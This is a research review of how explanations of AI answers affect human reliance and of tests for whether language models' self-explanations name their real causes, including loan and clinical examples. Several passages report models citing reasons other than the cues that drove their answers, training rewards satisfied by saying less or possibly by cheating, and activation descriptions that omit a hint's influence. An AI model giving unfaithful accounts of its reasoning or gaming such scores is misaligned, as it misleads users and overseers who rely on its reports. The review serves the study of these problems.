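People who see an AI system's answer usually do better than people who work alone, but the improvement may come entirely from the answer and not from any explanation shown with it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by revealing the answer before the explanation. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

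Researchers also have to separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, because otherwise an explanation that simply persuades people can look helpful. In the invented figures below, explanations raise a loan officer's acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both good and bad recommendations. Rejecting a bad recommendation counts as a correct decision.

| | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations accepted | Correct decisions if the system is right 90% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
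|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| With explanations | 80% | 60% | 76% | 60% |

The officer is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but with an accurate system the explanations seem to add eight points. Many researchers therefore make the AI wrong in 40% or 50% of cases, so that persuasion alone adds little or nothing. But the resulting accuracy figures don't apply to systems that are usually right, where overreliance is rarer and a persuasive text may do more good than harm on average.

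When a question has more than two possible answers, a participant can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a participant replaces with the right one.

### The first warnings

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in older studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%, so leaving the people out would have given the best results. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other, and assigned around 100 people to each version.

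People judging whether beer reviews were positive got 82% right alone, and the AI got 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when they also saw the influential words highlighted. On this task and on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, where most people could easily see the AI's mistakes, explanations instead made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong.

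No software could write acceptable explanations for the LSAT questions at the time, so one of the researchers condensed short ones from a preparation book and made up equally confident arguments for the wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that argued for the AI's two most likely answers instead of one, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy didn't improve. They may have doubted the AI's answer without knowing which other answer was right.

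Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Participants decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave its own answer. It explained some answers with a list of the ingredients it had recognised and others with four photographs of similar meals.

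Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, lists and photographs, 63% preferred the AI that gave lists, and they also trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not clearly differ between the two. People with either kind of explanation did better overall than people who saw only the AI's answer (74% against 68%), so the result is not evidence against explanations in general.

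A separate group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of judging the meals themselves. They preferred the photographs but did equally well with both kinds of explanation, so a prediction test would have missed the difference found when people judged the meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can judge a meal without reading it. A good score in a prediction test may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation helps busy readers.

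Later work found a similar gap between liking explanations and performing well. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people an AI's answers to questions about short passages. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse. The researchers note that this is partly due to the study's design, since the AI was wrong half the time and distrusting it was often the right choice.

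### Fuller and sparser explanations for doctors

In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) give a reason to doubt that shorter explanations are safer, even if long ones persuade too much. Seven clinicians considered fictional patients with balance disorders and received a diagnosis that appeared to come from software. The researchers had written the diagnoses themselves and made half of the set wrong. Four clinicians saw explanations that listed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results. The other three saw only the examination results.

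| | Fuller explanation | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Decisions that were right | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians who saw the fuller explanation were right about as often as those who saw the sparser one, but they tended to trust the software too much, while the others tended to trust it too little. One clinician with the fuller explanation accepted a diagnosis, saying "I guess this thing knows more than me." Clinicians with the sparser explanation assumed the software had ignored the patient's history because the explanation didn't mention it, so they relied on their own limited knowledge of balance disorders.

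The study is too small to show how common either mistake is, and Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests. One of the three clinicians with the sparser version accepted every diagnosis, right or wrong. Still, the comments show that readers can treat an omission as information about the system. A loan officer who reads only about the applicant's debt might similarly conclude that the system ignored income, and overrule a sound recommendation.

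### Exam problems that participants could not check

Most of these explanations were lists, highlights or one or two sentences. Palod and colleagues tested the longer texts that chatbots now produce. Their participants had finished high school and knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the entrance exam problems that the AI had answered. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right and earned a small payment for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

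Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition: the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after the answer existed.

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers a participant judged correct that were in fact wrong.

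| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
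| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust by this definition was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer. It is also unexpected given the abstract, where they describe these texts as "persuasive but not informative". They acknowledge the 47.3% in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't tell right from wrong by looking at an answer alone. That seems correct, because half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers by tossing a coin would have a false trust of 50%.

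The reasoning traces made people accept many more right answers, while the share of wrong answers they accepted stayed the same, so "persuasive but not informative" doesn't describe the traces either. It fits the one-sided argument better, since people who read that accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. In the table, both the arguments for and against and the summary of the trace led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary had a smaller effect. Palod and colleagues say that only the arguments for and against did this.

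All these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% is about 13 judgements and could easily be due to chance. The most promising version gave arguments on both sides. It was the only one with which people accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers, though they still accepted 46.9%. An argument against an answer gives readers a specific objection to consider, one they are unlikely to have thought of themselves. But Bansal and colleagues' earlier two-sided explanations had also increased doubt without making people more accurate, so the idea needs a larger test.

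### Well-written narratives and energy forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations rated as well written also help their readers. They used forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned the SHAP values behind each forecast into a short narrative. In an earlier study, such narratives had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

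The readers in this experiment were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. They made 2,730 judgements across five tasks. They had the SHAP values whether or not they saw a narrative, so the tests measured what the narratives added to those values.

| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
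| The same, in a test that included mismatched narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on false data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit from the narratives. For the first task, the results are compatible with the narratives doing anything from halving the odds of a correct judgement to raising them by about half. For the fourth, they are compatible with the narratives more than quadrupling the odds.

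In the fifth result, which is stronger, judges made worse decisions after reading narratives that were largely faithful to the forecasting model. Lukassen and colleagues fed the model false figures for past consumption, too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The narratives correctly described how the model had used these figures, but presented them as normal. Judges recognised the unreliable forecasts half as often with the narratives as without them. They also became slightly more likely to call the normal forecasts reliable (98.3% instead of 95.0%), so the narratives seem to have reassured them in general.

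Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives raised confidence whether or not their content was relevant. In the second task, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The increase with the mismatched narrative narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that narrative still had some substance, since it gave sensible reasons for another forecast. The increase in the first task could have been due to chance, and there was almost none in the third and fourth. The evidence that narratives generally raise confidence is therefore modest.

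The study used AI judges instead of people throughout, so it can't show how a household or an energy company's staff would react. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied a similar question with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive narrative. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people with narratives followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers also found signs that the more persuasive texts made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

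*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of decisions in which people accepted right advice or overruled wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This small gain came from people accepting more advice that happened to be right. They overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

### Experiments in which explanations or sources helped

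Some recent studies did find ways to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI chose between two possible answers to each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

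| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed much of that drop in agreement with wrong answers, although people rated answers with both as the best justified.

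Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so this doesn't prove that reading the sources caused the difference. All the sources were real and mostly accurate, and made-up links could have had the opposite effect.

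Three of the AI's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, however, this gap may reflect other differences between the questions.

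The largest benefit appeared in a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. People who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%, which was better than the AI's own 60%. With explanations, people agreed more often with the AI's right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% versus 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was far too large to be likely by chance.

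Written explanations brought no such benefit on visual puzzles. People who read them recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

In all the successful cases, readers could check the text against something other than the AI's claims. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can see whether each step of an argument follows. Kim's participants could open a source or compare two numbers in the same paragraph. Most of Palod's participants had no such way to check a chemistry answer. Fok and Weld, whom Pafla and colleagues cite, similarly argue that lists of important factors rarely let people verify a recommendation.

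But explanations don't always help, even when people can check them. Bansal's participants also had the whole LSAT question in front of them, and the explanations didn't help. Cohen and colleagues retested the same expert-written texts, and people who read them answered correctly 55.5% of the time, far less often than people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. The expert texts were at most two sentences long and argued convincingly even for wrong answers, so readers may have had few flaws to notice.

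Readers also need a reason to check the advice they are given. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile. In other experiments, systems that made people think before accepting advice also reduced overreliance, but people liked those systems less. A lender that chose a design by staff preference might therefore reject one that prevents mistakes.

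A loan officer's position is somewhere between these cases. The officer can compare a statement about income with the applicant's payslips, but nobody can check when the decision is made whether the applicant will repay. The applicant has to decide what to change or whether to object, rather than whether to accept the decision as correct. These experiments didn't test the applicant's choices.

### Useful explanations that do not describe the model

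An explanation can help people decide without saying anything true about how the model reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the explanations could hardly have described the model's reasoning, because the researchers first chose an answer, right or wrong, and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct. The resulting text is an argument about Brazil's population, which a reader can use to judge the claim without learning anything about ChatGPT. Similarly, a good argument about an LSAT question helps because it is sound or because its flaws are visible, and it would help just as much if a teacher had written it.

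Readers often mistake an explanation of an answer for an account of how the AI reached it. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took at least some of its explanations this way. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. Palod's participants made a similar mistake. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had arrived at its answer, even though the arguments came from a different model. They rated only 56.5% of the reasoning traces as helpful in this way, although the traces at least came from the model that gave the answer.

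A faithful explanation can also leave a reader with false beliefs about a model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people accurate explanations of two simple models, then asked about facts the explanations contained and matters they didn't cover. Lists of each factor's importance were among the easiest explanations to understand, but also among those people were most likely to read too much into, and the people who did so were overconfident. An applicant who reads in the long refusal letter that income earned 18 of 30 points could easily assume that a raise of two thirds would earn the other 12, which the letter doesn't say.

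An explanation can even score well in a decision experiment when it names the wrong cause. If the lender's system refuses people by postcode but the explanation cites an applicant's debts, an officer may check the file, find that the debts are too high and rightly refuse the loan. The explanation would count as a success, but the lender would still not know that its system uses postcodes, and the system could refuse the next applicant from the same street even if they had no debts.

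## Tests on the model itself: does the text name the real causes?

The lender could test whether its system uses postcodes by taking an application the system refused, changing only the postcode and running the system again. If the system now approves the loan, the postcode was a cause of the refusal, and an explanation that cites only the applicant's debts has left it out. Researchers test language models' explanations in the same way, and the result doesn't depend on how pleasant or persuasive the text is.

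### Changing a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced a simple test for written explanations. The researchers had a model answer a question and explain its answer, then inserted a word into the question and had the model do both again. If the new word changed the answer but did not appear in the new explanation, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported the same problem in reasoning traces. When prompts contained misleading cues, the models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

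Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran the insertion test on 75 models. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability that the text didn't settle the question, and its explanation was that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies this, and it didn't mention the building's color, even though adding the color had changed the answer.

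Atanasova and colleagues pointed out that failing the test is more informative than passing it. An explanation that passes by mentioning the inserted word can still be wrong about everything else.

### Why a list of everything should not pass

The obvious score is the share of influential edits that the explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which conveys no information. The lender's long letter has a similar advantage because it lists four factors, including postcode. If the lender switched to a system that used only postcodes, the letter would still mention the real cause, even though most of it would be false.

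A better score also counts the edits that made no difference. Suppose researchers make 100 edits, with these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit changes the output | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Edit doesn't change the output | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The simple score is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Siegel and colleagues instead calculate the correlation between influence and mention:

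correlation = (12 × 56 − 8 × 24) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 36 × 64) = 480 ÷ 1,920 = 0.25

The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the edits that mattered, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to whether an edit mattered. Repeating everything doesn't raise the score, because the text then mentions influential and irrelevant edits alike. An earlier version of the measure used the shift in the model's probabilities, which companies often don't disclose. The simpler version uses only the model's answers and accounts for 92% of the variation in the earlier one.

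The correlation has its own bias, against wordy explanations. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked for concise explanations rather than comprehensive ones, but this doesn't show that short explanations are more faithful. Most random edits don't change the model's output (on one data set, only 1.4% changed Qwen's answer), so a wordy explanation has many chances to mention something irrelevant and few to mention something that mattered. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 edits in the invented example had changed the output, and the explanations still mentioned 60% of those and 30% of the rest. The correlation would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, although the explanations would be just as good at separating real causes from irrelevant words.

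To remove this effect, the researchers gave each model five different instructions about length, including none at all. They plotted the share of influential edits mentioned against the share of irrelevant ones and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if the model can mention every influential edit and no others. Length instructions mostly moved a model along its curve, so that shorter explanations mentioned fewer irrelevant words but also fewer real causes. This is some evidence that short explanations are not inherently less faithful, but it also suggests that asking for more detail will not fix the problem.

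Within each family, larger models did better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the same trend on a different task, in which models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. There, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that worked.

Siegel and colleagues suggest a less encouraging reason for their trend. Common-sense questions often have one natural way to reach the answer. A capable model uses it and, because its developers trained it to write plausible explanations, also describes it. The explanation can therefore match the model's reasoning even if the model has no insight into its own workings. The match might then fail where an accurate explanation matters most, when the model has a reason that people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's postcode.

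Changing one thing at a time also misses causes that work together. With the lender's original system, a tester who cleared only the applicant's debt would see no change in the decision and conclude that debt was irrelevant. The long letter would then lose marks for mentioning it. The same problem would arise in the public housing case. Simple word matching adds more errors because it misses synonyms and counts "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention.

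### Hindi questions and English explanations

Another test starts from the words a model quotes as its evidence. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lost in Interpretation* to study a common arrangement in which customers write in one language and the company's staff read explanations in English. Two models had to classify texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, quote the words that supported each classification, and explain it in either the language of the text or English. The quotes stayed in the original language in both conditions, so the researchers could compare them directly.

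They first measured how much the quoted words overlapped with words people had given as reasons. Then they tested the quotation on the model in two ways. For *comprehensiveness*, they masked the quoted words and counted how often the classification changed. A high score means the classification depended on those words. This is narrower than completeness, which concerns everything that produced the output. For *sufficiency*, they masked everything except the quoted words and counted how often the classification stayed the same.

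The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on one of the three tasks, which is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The first number in each cell is for explanations in the language of the text, and the second is for explanations in English.

| Language of the text | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.597 → 0.516 | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 |
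| Hindi | 0.417 → 0.467 | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 |
| Arabic | 0.500 → 0.538 | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 |
| Bengali | 0.375 → 0.507 | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 |

When the model explained in English, the evidence it cited was closer to people's choices in three of the four languages, but the model depended on that evidence less in all four. Across both models and all three tasks, comprehensiveness, which measures this dependence, fell in all 24 comparisons (significantly in 19), while agreement with people rose in 16. The models classified the texts about equally well in both conditions, so they had not simply misunderstood the texts more often.

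One Hindi text described a woman who took an umbrella because it was raining, and the model had to judge whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its answer. Its English explanation quoted only the rain, and masking that did not change the answer.

Quotation length alone does not seem to explain this result. Masking a shorter quotation, as in this example, hides less of the text, so the answer is less likely to change. But a shorter quotation should also be less able to support the answer by itself, and sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons. The English condition seems to have led the models to quote words that support the answer well but that they did not need to reach it. People may well prefer such evidence. In a check with bilingual raters, agreement with human choices had a correlation of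 0.67 with how convincing the explanations seemed.

On hate speech, English often made both qualities worse. In one Chinese example, the model's evidence in the English condition left out the slur its classification had depended on and kept only the general hostility. These tests cover only the quoted words, so the sentences around them could still be false even when the quotation is right.

### Training models to report their causes

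Faithfulness and appeal to people can move in opposite directions, as in the cross-lingual results, but they don't have to. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, improved faithfulness by training a model to write reasoning traces that other models could follow. They cut each trace off after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length and had three "listener" models continue from there. The model earned a reward whenever a listener reached the model's own answer. This reward alone made the model less accurate, so the researchers added separate training on correct answers.

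Researchers tested the trained Qwen3-14B with hints such as "I think the answer is Option A". When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 2.5 percentage points more often than before training, on average across four sets of reasoning problems. An AI judge's legibility score also rose, from about 93 to 94 out of 100. The gains are small and no people rated the traces, so the study is only weak evidence that faithfulness and readability for people can rise together. It is still a counterexample to the idea that improving one must always worsen the other.

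A writer could cheat in this training by giving away its answer in the first few lines. Sivakumaran and colleagues stopped the trace early and forced an answer to see how much of the trace the model needed, a test that would probably reveal such cheating. After training, the model needed more of its trace on three of the four problem sets, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Mistakes inserted into the trace also affected its answers more. Siegel and colleagues call this dependence of the answer on the text causal faithfulness, and distinguish it from whether the text describes the decision correctly.

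The team also tried rewarding the model only for mentioning hints. On one problem set, it then acknowledged 71.2% of the hints that had changed its answer, up from 56.7%. But its accuracy fell, and its answers depended less on its trace than before any training. Judged by the hint score alone, this model would have seemed the most faithful.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a stricter reward. The model received it only if its explanation mentioned an edit that had changed its answer or left out one that had not. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, is asked why, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the new explanation should mention the secrecy. Otherwise, it should leave the word out. The edit had changed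 the answer in half of the training examples, so always mentioning it and never mentioning it were equally poor strategies.

The correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B on inserted words. On sentences giving a user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.66 and 0.61. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to a different kind of edit. Llama trained on inserted words reached only 0.18 on opinions, and the other combinations did no better. A lender that trained its system to mention the influence of postcodes couldn't assume that it would also mention the influence of an applicant's name.

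In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their answer. The models learned this fairly well, but their written explanations still tended to say that the edit had made no difference. A model can evidently have usable information about a cause and leave it out of its explanation.

The size of the gains is uncertain, because the researchers recorded which edits were influential before training and didn't update the list. A trained model may have changed its answers to fit the old list instead of learning to describe its current decisions. Its explanations also became shorter, especially when it detected no influence, which avoids false mentions but leaves readers with less context.

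An older method identifies the causes by removing words, so the model doesn't have to discover them itself. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, and trained the model to name that word. Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 settings. But when the larger of their two models named the most important word in a sentence about someone's mood or opinion, removing that word changed the model's answer only 25.5% of the time, up from 14.0%.

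### Three objections to editing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind don't suit self-explanations by language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so an answer may change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit. Even a tiny edit, such as removing a comma, can change the answer. Edited inputs can also be so unnatural that the model reacts to their strangeness, for instance by refusing to answer.

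Siegel and colleagues and Cheah and colleagues partly answer the first objection by setting their models to choose the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the variation. But many people use chatbots with that variation switched on, and answers from commercial services can vary even with it switched off. A more complete test would ask the original question many times and count an edit as influential only if it changed the answers more than repeating the question did.

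The cross-lingual study answers the second objection well. Banerjee and colleagues rewrote their instructions in five ways. For Hindi, results typically varied by about 0.03 between versions, while comprehensiveness dropped by 0.258 when the explanation was in English. Wording can't plausibly account for a drop that large.

Instability may still account for an individual case. Perhaps any adjective before "building" would have changed Qwen's answer about the man sweeping. An explanation that named "greyish" as the cause would then pass the test but mislead the reader, who would learn more from being told that the answer was unstable. Researchers could check for this by inserting several unrelated words in the same place.

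The replies to the third objection are weaker. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rank the edited sentences by how natural they sounded and kept the top 5%, after finding that many in the top 20% were still very odd. The sentences they kept include one about pupils who "exultantly enjoy a field trip". Masking words makes text even less natural, since few ordinary texts have gaps in place of their most important words. Hints are more realistic, because users do tell chatbots what they think the answer is. A change of postcode on a loan application is also ordinary, so the objection has little force against the lender's experiment.

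Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still call a review positive after someone removes every positive word. They accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words, so their objection partly supports the tests.

The objections are strongest when researchers judge a single explanation. They matter less when researchers compare two systems, or two ways of prompting one system, on the same edits, because random variation and odd sentences affect both sides of the comparison. Herrewijnen and colleagues still need some test of faithfulness, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

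### Scoring descriptions of a model's internal states

Editing the input can show that a factor mattered, but not what happened inside the model, so researchers who describe neurons or activations in words need a different kind of score. To score its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, OpenAI had a language model read each description and predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a text, then compared the predictions with the real activity. As with other prediction tests, a description of something that merely accompanies the neuron's real trigger can score well on texts where the two appear together and poorly on others.

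Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their descriptions by reconstruction. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few lines of English, and a second copy, which sees only the English, tries to recover the original numbers. The score compares its error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the description was no better than guessing. The three Claude models in the study scored between about 0.6 and 0.8, so a short English text can preserve much of the information. The researchers train both copies to raise this score.

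Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a high score shows only that a description identifies the right state. In their example, the first part of a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part says that "it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The second copy may need only the first part to find the state. If so, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged, and a false account of the state's purpose could score just as well. They compare this with a witness whose description is good enough for the police to pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what he did on the night in question.

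The rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks like a counterexample. Editing the description often changed the model's rhyme, so the description must have been somehow connected to what the state does. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from changing the model's state and watching its behavior, and that the reconstruction score could not have supplied it. They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise using other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest. But independent confirmation is hardest to get for the states auditors most want to find, such as hidden goals.

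Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a reconstruction score, however high, can't guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. Suppose the first copy started writing "dog" wherever it now writes "cat", and the second copy learned to swap the words back. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would believe something false.

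Denamganaï also tested existing descriptions for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with about 95 conversations each. These descriptions were better at identifying a state than at describing it truthfully. Automated judges could usually tell from them which conversation a state came from, but did much worse at choosing between a true account of the conversation and fluent false versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is a judge's score with the wrong evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

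The same study included a version of the hint test. A simple statistical classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), descriptions of Qwen3-8B's states stopped getting better at revealing a hint's influence after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's classifier result suggests that activations can contain this information even when the descriptions omit it, although the two studies used different models and tests.

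Bazzani and Mossing also found that as training went on, the reconstruction score kept improving but the descriptions became less informative. They were less likely to reveal when a book was written or to mention a suitable method for a mathematical problem. Still, for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

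Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce invented details by rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones during the last part of training. The descriptions became considerably more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive, another case of a model satisfying a score by saying less. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on such claims as a minimum for the error rate on claims nobody can check, such as what the model intended. After this training, that minimum could be far below the real error rate on uncheckable claims, because the model has learned to avoid errors only in claims that can be checked.

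## Automatic scores and AI judges

Testing an explanation on the model requires access to the model and many runs. A lender that sends thousands of letters, or a researcher comparing ten systems, may prefer a score that software can calculate from the text alone. Researchers call this a *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality they want to measure. It is useful only if it rises and falls with that quality.

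### Readability formulas

Flesch Reading Ease is a standard formula for English texts:

score = 206.835 − (1.015 × words per sentence) − (84.6 × syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text, and most ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. The hypothetical lender's sentence "Your debt is too high" has five words of one syllable each:

206.835 − (1.015 × 5) − (84.6 × 1) = 117.16

"Your pay is too low" also has five words of one syllable, so it scores about 117 too. If the applicant has heavy debts and a good salary, the sentence about debt is true and the one about pay is false, but they get the same score. Even "High too is debt your" scores 117, because the formula doesn't include word order.

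The lender could still use the formula in software to find low-scoring sentences in thousands of letters within seconds. For example, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the typical wording of US refusal notices, scores about 18, although it tells the applicant much the same thing as "Your pay is too low". The formula would miss short words that readers don't know. "There is a lien on your home" scores about 115, but many people have never heard of a lien, which is a creditor's legal claim on a property.

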